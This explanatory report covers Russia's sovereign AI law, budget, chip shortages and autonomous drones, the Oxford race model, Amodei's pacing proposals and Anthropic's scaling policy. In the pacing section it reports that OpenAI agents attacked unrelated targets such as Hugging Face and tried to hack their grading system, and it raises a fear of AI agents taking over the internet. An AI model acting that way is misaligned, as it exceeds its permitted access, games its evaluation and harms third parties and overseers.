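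Russian models have attracted little interest abroad. Konstantin Shatalin of the Higher School of Economics says they cannot yet properly replace American or Chinese models and lack comparable export potential, according to a Berliner Zeitung article. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's download page showed 1,308 downloads in a month, although Sber also offers the model in other formats. Sber hopes to sell "friendly" governments models trained on their countries' own content. Sber executive Alexander Vedyakhin conceded that these would at first be "not as smart" as Anthropic's or DeepSeek's in some areas, but said they would match traditional values, according to *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains but Excels at Traditional Values*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media.

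## Russia's sovereign AI programme: law, money, chips, people and the war

To gain official status in Russia, AI models must reflect the same traditional values that Sber offers foreign governments. On 26 July 2026 Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, Russia's first nationwide law on AI, which favours models that Russian companies build and run inside the country. The law is part of a wider effort to reduce Russia's dependence on foreign AI, but the state has put little money into that effort, and Russia lacks the chips and many of the specialists it would need.

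### Sovereign and national models

The law applies only to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters that can serve as a basis for other software. The size threshold is low, since GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 432 billion parameters, but the definition excludes most specialised systems. The Gaidar Institute, an economic research centre in Moscow, gives a bank's credit-scoring model and a factory's fault detector as examples of systems the law does not cover (*Новые законы в России*, 2026).

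A developer can seek sovereign or national status for its model. *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), by the law firm Pepeliaev Group, lists the conditions. For both statuses, the Russian state or a Russian citizen with no other nationality must control more than half the votes in the company. The model must answer users and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The developer must also obtain confirmation that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

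The two statuses differ in how much foreign material they allow. For a sovereign model, a Russian company must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. For a national model, a Russian company must control the essential characteristics but may use foreign components with open-source licences. This appears to allow retraining Alibaba's Qwen. In June the cybersecurity site SecurityLab matched Sber to the sovereign category and Yandex to the national one in *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026). Yandex has since trained Alice AI Foundation from scratch, so it may now have a candidate for sovereign status too.

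Pepeliaev Group's list contains no condition on where the chips come from. The Gaidar Institute interprets the sovereign category more strictly, as excluding all foreign programs and infrastructure. If infrastructure includes chips, no model could qualify for several years, because Russia does not expect to have its own AI accelerators before about 2029.

The government can reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models with either status, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It can also offer the models' developers state support and access to government data for training.

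The copyright exemption may matter as much. Developers of sovereign and national models will be able to train on protected works without permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is publicly available without technical barriers. The Gaidar Institute points out that authors will have no right to refuse, or even to learn that a developer has used their work. The exemption is valuable in Russia because good Russian text is scarce. According to Инк, researchers at ITMO University say library collections, archives and professional databases could noticeably improve Russian models, but much of this material exists only on paper.

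The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The copyright exemption, the two statuses and the developers' duties to secure and document their models start on 1 March 2027, so no model has either status yet. If the government then reserves a sector, organisations can keep the models already in use there until September 2032, provided the data stay in Russia, according to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). A ministry that installs Qwen before March 2027 could therefore keep it for another five and a half years.

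### Does the law favour Sber and Yandex?

Natalya Kasperskaya, who runs the data-security company InfoWatch and chairs an association of Russian software developers, argues that the law serves only Sber and Yandex. She had worked on an earlier bill that would have restricted AI in education, public administration and law-making, and had the security services and a group of research bodies test models and certify them as "trusted". The digital ministry dropped the restrictions and the certification scheme. According to ComNews' *Глава АРПП раскритиковала законопроект Минцифры об ИИ* (2026), she complained that "sovereign" describes only where a model comes from and doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

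After parliament passed the law, Kasperskaya told RTVI that Russia had only one sovereign model, Sber's, and could no more catch up in large models than someone walking along a railway line could catch the train. She wanted the state and companies to buy Russian products for narrower tasks instead, such as machine vision, logistics and information security. Her company, InfoWatch, would benefit from that policy, although Russia's lack of chips partly supports her argument.

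Whether the law creates a duopoly depends on rules the government has yet to write. If it opens the reserved sectors to national models, companies such as T-Bank and MTS could compete with retrained versions of Qwen, provided they meet the ownership conditions. If it requires sovereign models, the choice will be limited to Sber and perhaps Yandex. Artem Karpov, an executive at АрхиТех ИИ, told ComNews he would not say anyone wrote the law for particular companies, but said that rules built around foundation models inevitably strengthen firms that already have computing power and data. The law firm Firm.One warned in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026) that state support and reserved markets could lead the competition authority to treat these developers as dominant. Sber and Yandex would have a large advantage even without the law, because few other Russian companies could afford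 to train a large model from scratch.

### How much the state spends

The federal AI project is a small part of a national project called Data Economy, which began in 2025 and has a budget of more than 1.5 trillion roubles (about $19 billion) up to 2030. Most of the money goes to digital government services. These are some of the figures from the draft federal budget of October 2026, in billions of roubles, as reported in CNews' *В нацпроект «Экономика данных» власти потратят более 470 миллиардов* (2026):

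| Part of the project | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital government | 80.5 | 85.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Training IT specialists | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| **Whole national project** | **169.4** | **147.1** |

AI gets 6% of the 2027 total, or about $110 million, which pays for things such as courses for top AI students and research grants. The draft budget sets aside just over 35 billion roubles for AI from 2027 to 2029, according to ПРАЙМ. If spending in 2025 and 2030 is similar to spending in the years between, the six-year total will be about 66 billion roubles, or $0.85 billion. DeepSeek raised almost 19 times as much in one funding round in autumn 2026.

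Vedomosti reported in November that the government could raise its AI budget by 60% to get Russian models into more industries. If the increase applied to 2027, that year's budget would be a little under 14 billion roubles.

Companies spend far more on AI than the federal project does. Russian organisations spent 281 billion roubles (about $3.6 billion) on introducing and using AI in 2025, up from 123 billion in 2022, according to official statistics cited by the Gaidar Institute. The institute calculates that spending will pass the government's 2030 target of 850 billion if it keeps growing at the same average rate. But these figures include spending by every bank and factory that adopts AI, so they are a poor guide to spending on building models.

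All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion for AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews, which does not give a source for the estimate. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned capital spending of $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026, which is 250 to 440 times as much. This ratio overstates the American lead because the American figure includes buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. If only half of it went on AI hardware, the ratio would still be more than 100 to one.

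### Chips and electricity

Russia would struggle to spend a much larger budget, because few suppliers will sell it AI chips. The Wall Street Journal found from United Nations trade data that Russia's imports of GPUs and similar chips were 84% lower in 2024 than before the war, as To Vima reported. Over the same period, the share coming from China and Hong Kong rose from 22% to 92%. These figures imply that imports from China and Hong Kong fell by about a third, while imports from everywhere else almost disappeared.

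Russian companies relied for years on smuggling, much of which trade statistics miss. Novaya Gazeta Europe reported that this grey market shrank from thousands of servers in 2024 to a few dozen in 2026. At the usual eight accelerators per server, DeepSeek's cluster for training V3 would have filled 256 servers. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who now works in London, told the Journal that Russians can buy chips through intermediaries but struggle to get them in large numbers.

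China is unlikely to meet Russia's demand for AI chips soon. Its manufacturers make too few accelerators for their own market and serve domestic customers first, so Russian buyers wait years, according to bne IntelliNews. Russian chipmakers hope to produce 28-nanometre chips by 2030, while SMIC in China already uses a far more advanced 7-nanometre process. The Russian company Baikal expects to launch its AI accelerators in 2029 or 2030.

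Electricity is another obstacle. Most Russian AI developers work in the Moscow region, where utilities are refusing to connect new data centres because the grid has no spare capacity. Russia's data centres, including those not used for AI, have a total capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts. A single xAI site near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts.

The Russian government has set itself a small target for computing power. Its AI strategy aims to raise national capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. The number of chips this represents depends on the precision of the calculations. At the 16-bit precision common in AI, one exaflop equals about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100s, half as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. At the 64-bit precision engineers usually use to rank supercomputers, it equals about 30,000, still a small fraction of the number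 that smugglers are thought to have brought into China.

Sanctions have not stopped Russia from training large models. A company with a modest stock of chips from earlier years can still do a training run as large as DeepSeek V3's. But that leaves fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, and each new generation of models needs more chips.

### The specialists who left

Russian officials, who have no reason to exaggerate the number, say at least 100,000 IT specialists of all kinds left Russia in 2022 and have not returned. For AI in particular, the Journal quotes an estimate that 70 to 80% of the most talented people have gone. The estimate comes from Anna Fedosova, a co-founder of a Prague start-up who used to work in the Russian industry. The article gives no method for it, and it could easily be too high.

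The state hopes to train replacements. Its strategy calls for 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. The Labour Ministry still expects a shortage of more than 400,000 IT workers by then, and new graduates cannot quickly replace researchers with ten years' experience. However, Sber and Yandex have kept enough engineers to train models from scratch, so a lack of people is probably a smaller obstacle than a lack of chips.

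Some of the talent and money Russia lost went to Nebius, the former Dutch parent company of Yandex. In 2024 it sold Yandex's Russian business to a group of Russian investors, kept several international projects and took its current name. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, runs Nebius from the Netherlands. The company rents out AI computing power, and in 2025 it signed a multi-billion-dollar contract with Microsoft. Sanctions would make such a deal impossible for a company based in Russia, and Kiselev (2026) adds in the Carnegie article *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its data.

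### Drones that find their own targets

The Russian state is much more successful at putting small AI systems into weapons. The most detailed public account is *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. It draws on Russian policy documents, more than 150 Telegram channels, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and other sources.

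Russia uses automatic target tracking at scale in the Molniya, an attack drone that civilian engineers first built in garages and that initially cost about $300 in its basic form. The operator picks a target and locks onto it. If Ukrainian jamming then cuts the radio link, software on the drone follows the moving, high-contrast shape in the camera image and steers towards it, though it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Every version now in mass production has this software. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated attack drone that costs around $50,000.

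The V2U goes further by looking for targets itself. It carries up to three kilograms of explosive and runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network for recognising objects, on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and similar devices. V2Us that Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have guided them at least part of the time. Those recovered in October and November had no communication equipment. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

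The missing modems are strong evidence that nobody was controlling the later drones in flight. The evidence that V2Us make decisions as a group is weaker. CSIS describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then struck. Versions without modems had not yet appeared, so an operator may have been involved. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

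CSIS traced 705 AI-related components from recovered Russian drones and other unmanned systems to the companies behind them. Companies headquartered in the United States supplied more than half, including 69% of the memory, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9% of all the components.

The Journal found that 92% of imported AI chips come from China and Hong Kong, but it looked at which country shipped them, while CSIS looked at whose brand was on a part. Both results make sense if dealers in China and Hong Kong resell American parts. In November 2025 Putin insisted that defence and the security services use only Russian AI, and the V2U drone, with its American processor, falls well short of that. The AI law does not cover the drone's software, since even the largest standard version of YOLOv5 has fewer than 100 million parameters.

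### Filtering the internet and controlling answers

The state also spends heavily on controlling information. The October budget documents cut Data Economy by 28 billion roubles for 2026 to 2028 but gave cybersecurity an extra 30.8 billion, according to CNews' *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28 миллиардов* (2026). That increase is nearly as large as the AI project's whole budget for 2027 to 2029. Most cybersecurity money goes to a body under Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, to run a national system that includes equipment for filtering internet traffic. CNews describes the system as protection against threats, but the state also uses the equipment to block websites. It is unclear how much of the system relies on AI.

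The values test makes control over what AI models tell people part of the law. The government has not yet published the criteria or named the examiners. The Gaidar Institute warns that developers therefore cannot know in advance whether their models will pass, and that officials could decide arbitrarily or take bribes. A model that fails could lose access to the reserved sectors, so developers have a strong reason to make their models avoid politically sensitive answers.

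An earlier draft, from March 2026, went further. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* argued that the draft's central purpose was to control what users ask and what machines answer. According to CSIS, it also exempted defence and security uses. Parliament passed a much narrower law in July, but Firm.One reported that officials were still working on the March bill.

### Weak institutions or borrowed models?

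Kiselev blames Russia's absence from the AI race on its political system. He recalls a 2016 conference where Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science, told officials they wanted "the milk without the cow". Graham meant that Russia had often invented technology but failed to turn it into successful businesses, because property rights were weak and courts were not independent. Kiselev also compares Russia with Iran, where a technology boom in the 2010s ended when members of the elite seized the companies.

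Some of his evidence predates the full-scale invasion. In 2020 the Russian stock market was worth 45% of GDP, compared with 80% in China and 195% in the United States, so Russian companies had less access to investors' money even before the sanctions made the problem worse.

China is the obvious objection to Kiselev's broader claim that countries ruled by a small circle stagnate technologically. Its courts, like Russia's, are not independent, and its government can forbid company founders to travel, yet its developers are within months of the American frontier. China has a far larger home market, more private capital and more researchers than Russia, and these seem to matter more than the political system alone. Kiselev is more convincing about why people such as Volozh succeed abroad with businesses they could not have built in Russia.

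A CSIS study argues that Russia can be dangerous without winning the AI race. It finds that Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. Its claim that they do this instead of training large models from scratch is too broad, given what Sber and Yandex have built, but is more accurate for military work. The study also finds that companies selling to both civilian and military customers integrate AI best, because they can collect more data, test in real conditions and retrain their software. It supports this with individual cases and does not measure how much the war data improve the models.

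The two views are compatible because developing a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, a large power supply and billions of dollars that investors are willing to lose, while an autonomous drone needs a free neural network, a camera and one small computer. Sanctions have greatly reduced Russia's supply of data-centre chips, but four years into the war, American parts still make up more than half of the AI components in its recovered drones. These parts are ordinary commercial electronics, which are much harder than data-centre chips to keep from a determined buyer.

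## Whether a lead over China makes room to slow down

If American developers slow down, China could overtake them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges this danger but thinks a country can slow down by about as much as it is ahead, so a wider lead over China would leave more time for safety work. Researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute modelled this kind of race in 2013.

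### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

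A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the losers' enmity towards the winner. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The trailing team can win only if its own safety is below s − Δ. Its best winning choice is just under that level, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the trailing team gets s(1 − e) on average. Cutting corners therefore pays if

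s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can choose any level of safety up to Δ/e without giving the trailing team a reason to undercut it. If Δ/e is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can keep safety at 0.3 at most and still win, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, it can raise safety to 0.6. If it tried 0.8, the trailing team would expect a payoff of 0.5 from cutting corners and only 0.4 from losing, so it would cut corners and win.

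Halving enmity helps safety as much as doubling the lead. The enmity in the formula also applies to the trailing team, so a policy that widens the lead can reduce safety if it makes the rival more afraid of losing. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the level of safety the leader can maintain falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, ability usually decides the race and cutting corners gains little. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

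| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has little room for precautions. With enmity of 0.5, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, because a leader can see when it has room for precautions. More competitors usually raise the risk. With µ and enmity both at 1 and every team's capability known to all, the chance of disaster rises from 67% for two teams to 83% for five.

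In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the task was. Testers now publish scores for new models within days, so today's competitors are closer to full knowledge of each other's capabilities.

The model is very simple. Its teams cannot copy one another, and their capabilities never change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements such as uncertain information, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. Nobody knows what value of Δ corresponds to a six-month lead, so the formula can show the direction of a policy's effect but not how many months a government can spare.

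### Adding a regulator

The 2013 model has no government, but one is easy to add. Suppose a law sets a minimum level of safety for the leader alone, as an American law would. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader already chooses safety of 0.3, so a legal minimum of 0.3 changes nothing. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader loses the race. The trailing team can win with safety just under 0.2, and it will do so because defeat is worth nothing to it. The law therefore raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 80%.

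If the law instead binds both teams to a minimum safety level of 0.4, the trailing team cannot go any lower, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win. The chance of disaster falls to 30%. The model therefore supports both the warning that strict American rules would help China and the case for a treaty that includes China.

### Amodei's plan

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier development. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

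Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September and called for slower progress now. His first reason was that since about the summer AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet.

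By pacing, Amodei means giving companies time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, while training continues. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because companies could otherwise face legal trouble for coordinating.
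3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step depends on the lead over China. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than that lead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad. He also wanted it to prevent unauthorised distillation. He expected these measures to widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years.

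Anthropic had made a similar case in its policy paper on 2028, contrasting a commanding lead for democracies with a close contest, which it considers destabilising. In the Oxford model, too, a leader in a close contest with a hostile rival has almost no room for safety.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two for safety work, before models reach critical abilities, could greatly reduce the risk. He also says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even a 12-month lead would barely cover the shortest period he asks for, and using all of it would leave American companies with no lead.

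Each leading American company's closest rivals are other American companies. They are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone loses ground to them before it loses ground to China. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. A lead over China therefore makes room to slow down only if the American companies slow down together.

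### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

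In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed principles for a federal law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competitors are. If the pause set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up about a fifth of American models' six- to seven-month lead over Chinese ones.

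The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown, thinks the real effect is far smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group considers slightly too low. The delay postpones one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

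| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, adopted throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all developers | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous. If the rule did not slow China at all, it could cut the American lead by half or more by the time AI could do most office work.

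The six-week delay, by contrast, uses up almost none of the lead and adds almost no time before AI becomes dangerous. But this estimate leaves out much of the reason for the delay. Theft of the weights of Anthropic's next model could erase its lead at once, and six more weeks of security work could prevent that even if dangerous capabilities arrived only three days later than they otherwise would. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, also noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, which may reduce its lead more than the delay does.

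Outsiders cannot easily verify any of this. Tech Trenches pointed out that only Anthropic knew the original date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. Since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepted that Anthropic had postponed something. Embedded evaluators might be able to check the dates, but thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them everything that employee-like access should include. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not think the delay would seriously hurt the company, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

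### "But China"

American companies were warning about Chinese competition long before Chinese models came close to theirs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2017, when Beijing published its plan to lead the world in AI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The investor Marc Andreessen later opposed AI safety rules by arguing that the greatest risk of AI was Chinese dominance. On 21 January 2025, six days before DeepSeek's success shook the stock market, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War".

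Some of these people probably believed what they said, but many also had contracts to win or regulation to avoid. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that attaching the word China to a proposal was enough to get it through Washington.

Trump used the argument against Amodei in September 2026, saying that the United States was ahead and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, also replied to Amodei. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses his reply, mainly whether product liability law could ensure safety without a slowdown and what benefits, such as cancer cures, would be lost in an 18-month pause. Amodei had not proposed a pause. In his second essay he argued that companies should be liable for the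 harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone would not ensure safety.

Qian objects that no lead ever seems large enough. Several people in Washington told Qian that tighter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but none could say how large a lead would be enough. Amodei does not give a number either. Qian thinks the obstacle is psychological, because each time benchmarks show China behind, people point to some other Chinese strength.

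China's surveillance system and huge online population, for example, give it less of a data advantage than people suppose. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and that large Chinese platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their posts. Chinese and American developers therefore pretrain on mostly the same, largely Western, internet. Raw surveillance data is also of little use for post-training, and Chinese companies still buy specialised data for it.

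The record supports Qian. Washington did not treat the gap as an opportunity to slow down in May 2024, when it was longest. Warnings about China were common both before and after the gap narrowed. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small exception, since the company decided it could spare the time even though it puts the American lead at no more than a year. But politicians will have to decide beforehand how large a lead must be if they are to treat it as permission to slow down.

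### Does slowing down help China?

The simplest objection to slowing down is that China would keep its current speed and overtake the United States. This assumes that China could progress as quickly without American advances. In an article on how a slowdown would affect Chinese AI, ChinaTalk argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, and compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They distil American models, learn from published methods, and buy specialised data more cheaply a few months after American companies do.

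ChinaTalk estimates how much distillation helps China, starting from the Institute for Progress's figures. Judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past, the American companies' 16-fold compute advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch AI measures. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any help from the American frontier.

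These numbers give a rough estimate of how much limits on compute would shrink the American lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. If American developers gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months. That is a large part of the lead but not all of it, which is consistent with ChinaTalk's conclusion that under such limits the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but stay ahead.

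Holding finished models back for longer safety tests would reduce the lead even less. If American companies waited an extra six months before each release, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to train on the new models' outputs. The gap might stay the same, or even grow. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that if American companies slowed down, China would have weaker models and methods to steal.

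In the Oxford model, the two teams' capabilities are independent, so every step the leader takes towards safety uses up part of its lead. If the trailing team depends on the leader's models, those steps slow the trailing team too, so the leader loses less of its lead and can choose a level of safety above Δ/e.

This protection disappears if American companies stop Chinese developers from copying their models, as Amodei wants. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with similar defences, has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the Chinese lag should grow, but Chinese developers would also depend less on when American companies release their models. A month of American delay would then shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

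ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through computers abroad, and users can still see a model's actions in a programming task when its reasoning is hidden. The institute's estimate also depends on its assumption that compute determines the lead.

Ordinary safety rules cost much less than slowing down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would cost 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. The estimate excludes a pause, which most supporters want only if China pauses too. The writer is sympathetic to AI safety, but even a cost ten times higher would be small compared with the compute advantage.

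Lifland disagrees with Amodei. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed, the United States would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. According to thezvi, he still argues in the second essay that the United States can restrain China by other means and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

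### Beijing's reaction and the September talks

Widening the lead can also speed up the contest. Qian notes that the United States could get further ahead by advancing its own AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, one of the two developments that made Amodei want to slow down. It could also hold China back, but that could make Beijing more determined to catch up.

China's commerce ministry called the plan in Amodei's first essay a Cold War script, according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state newspaper Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by saying that global pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. The Russian state outlet Sputnik carried the interview in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

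Another state newspaper, China Daily, compared the American companies' proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It also cited the success of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models as evidence that American restrictions had failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chinese state media have an interest in discrediting the restrictions. But the Oxford model lends some support to Xiang's complaint, since restrictions that make China more afraid of losing could reduce how much safety a given lead allows.

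Beijing can also retaliate. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in 2025 under which China kept supplying rare earths, metals that weapons makers and electronics firms need, in return for lower tariffs. Kyle Chan warned that tougher action could put those supplies at risk, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

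The two governments held their first AI dialogue in 2024, under President Joe Biden, and were planning another on AI safety when Xi went to Washington in September 2026. The visit produced one concrete step on AI. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation.

If one country's AI system gets out of control or attacks the other's networks, a hotline lets its government quickly tell the other that it did not order the attack. A hotline does not limit how fast either side trains new models, and it does not let either side check what the other is building, which Amodei's third step would require. But it could make the two governments less suspicious of each other, and so lower the enmity that limits safety as much as a short lead does in the Oxford model.

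## Anthropic and OpenAI: safety rules that depend on rivals

The Oxford race model predicts that developers with close rivals will take fewer precautions. If it is right, the effect should appear in the rules developers write for themselves. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies now openly tie some precautions to what other developers do.

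### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified dangerous ability, the company had to have specified safeguards ready. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It includes classifiers that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

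Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

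The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. On paper, the promise had therefore depended on rivals for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it altogether.

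### Version 3.0 and what it requires

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it moved more demanding measures, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, to its recommendations for the industry.

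Two kinds of document partly replace the promise to pause. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets nonbinding public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic may justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

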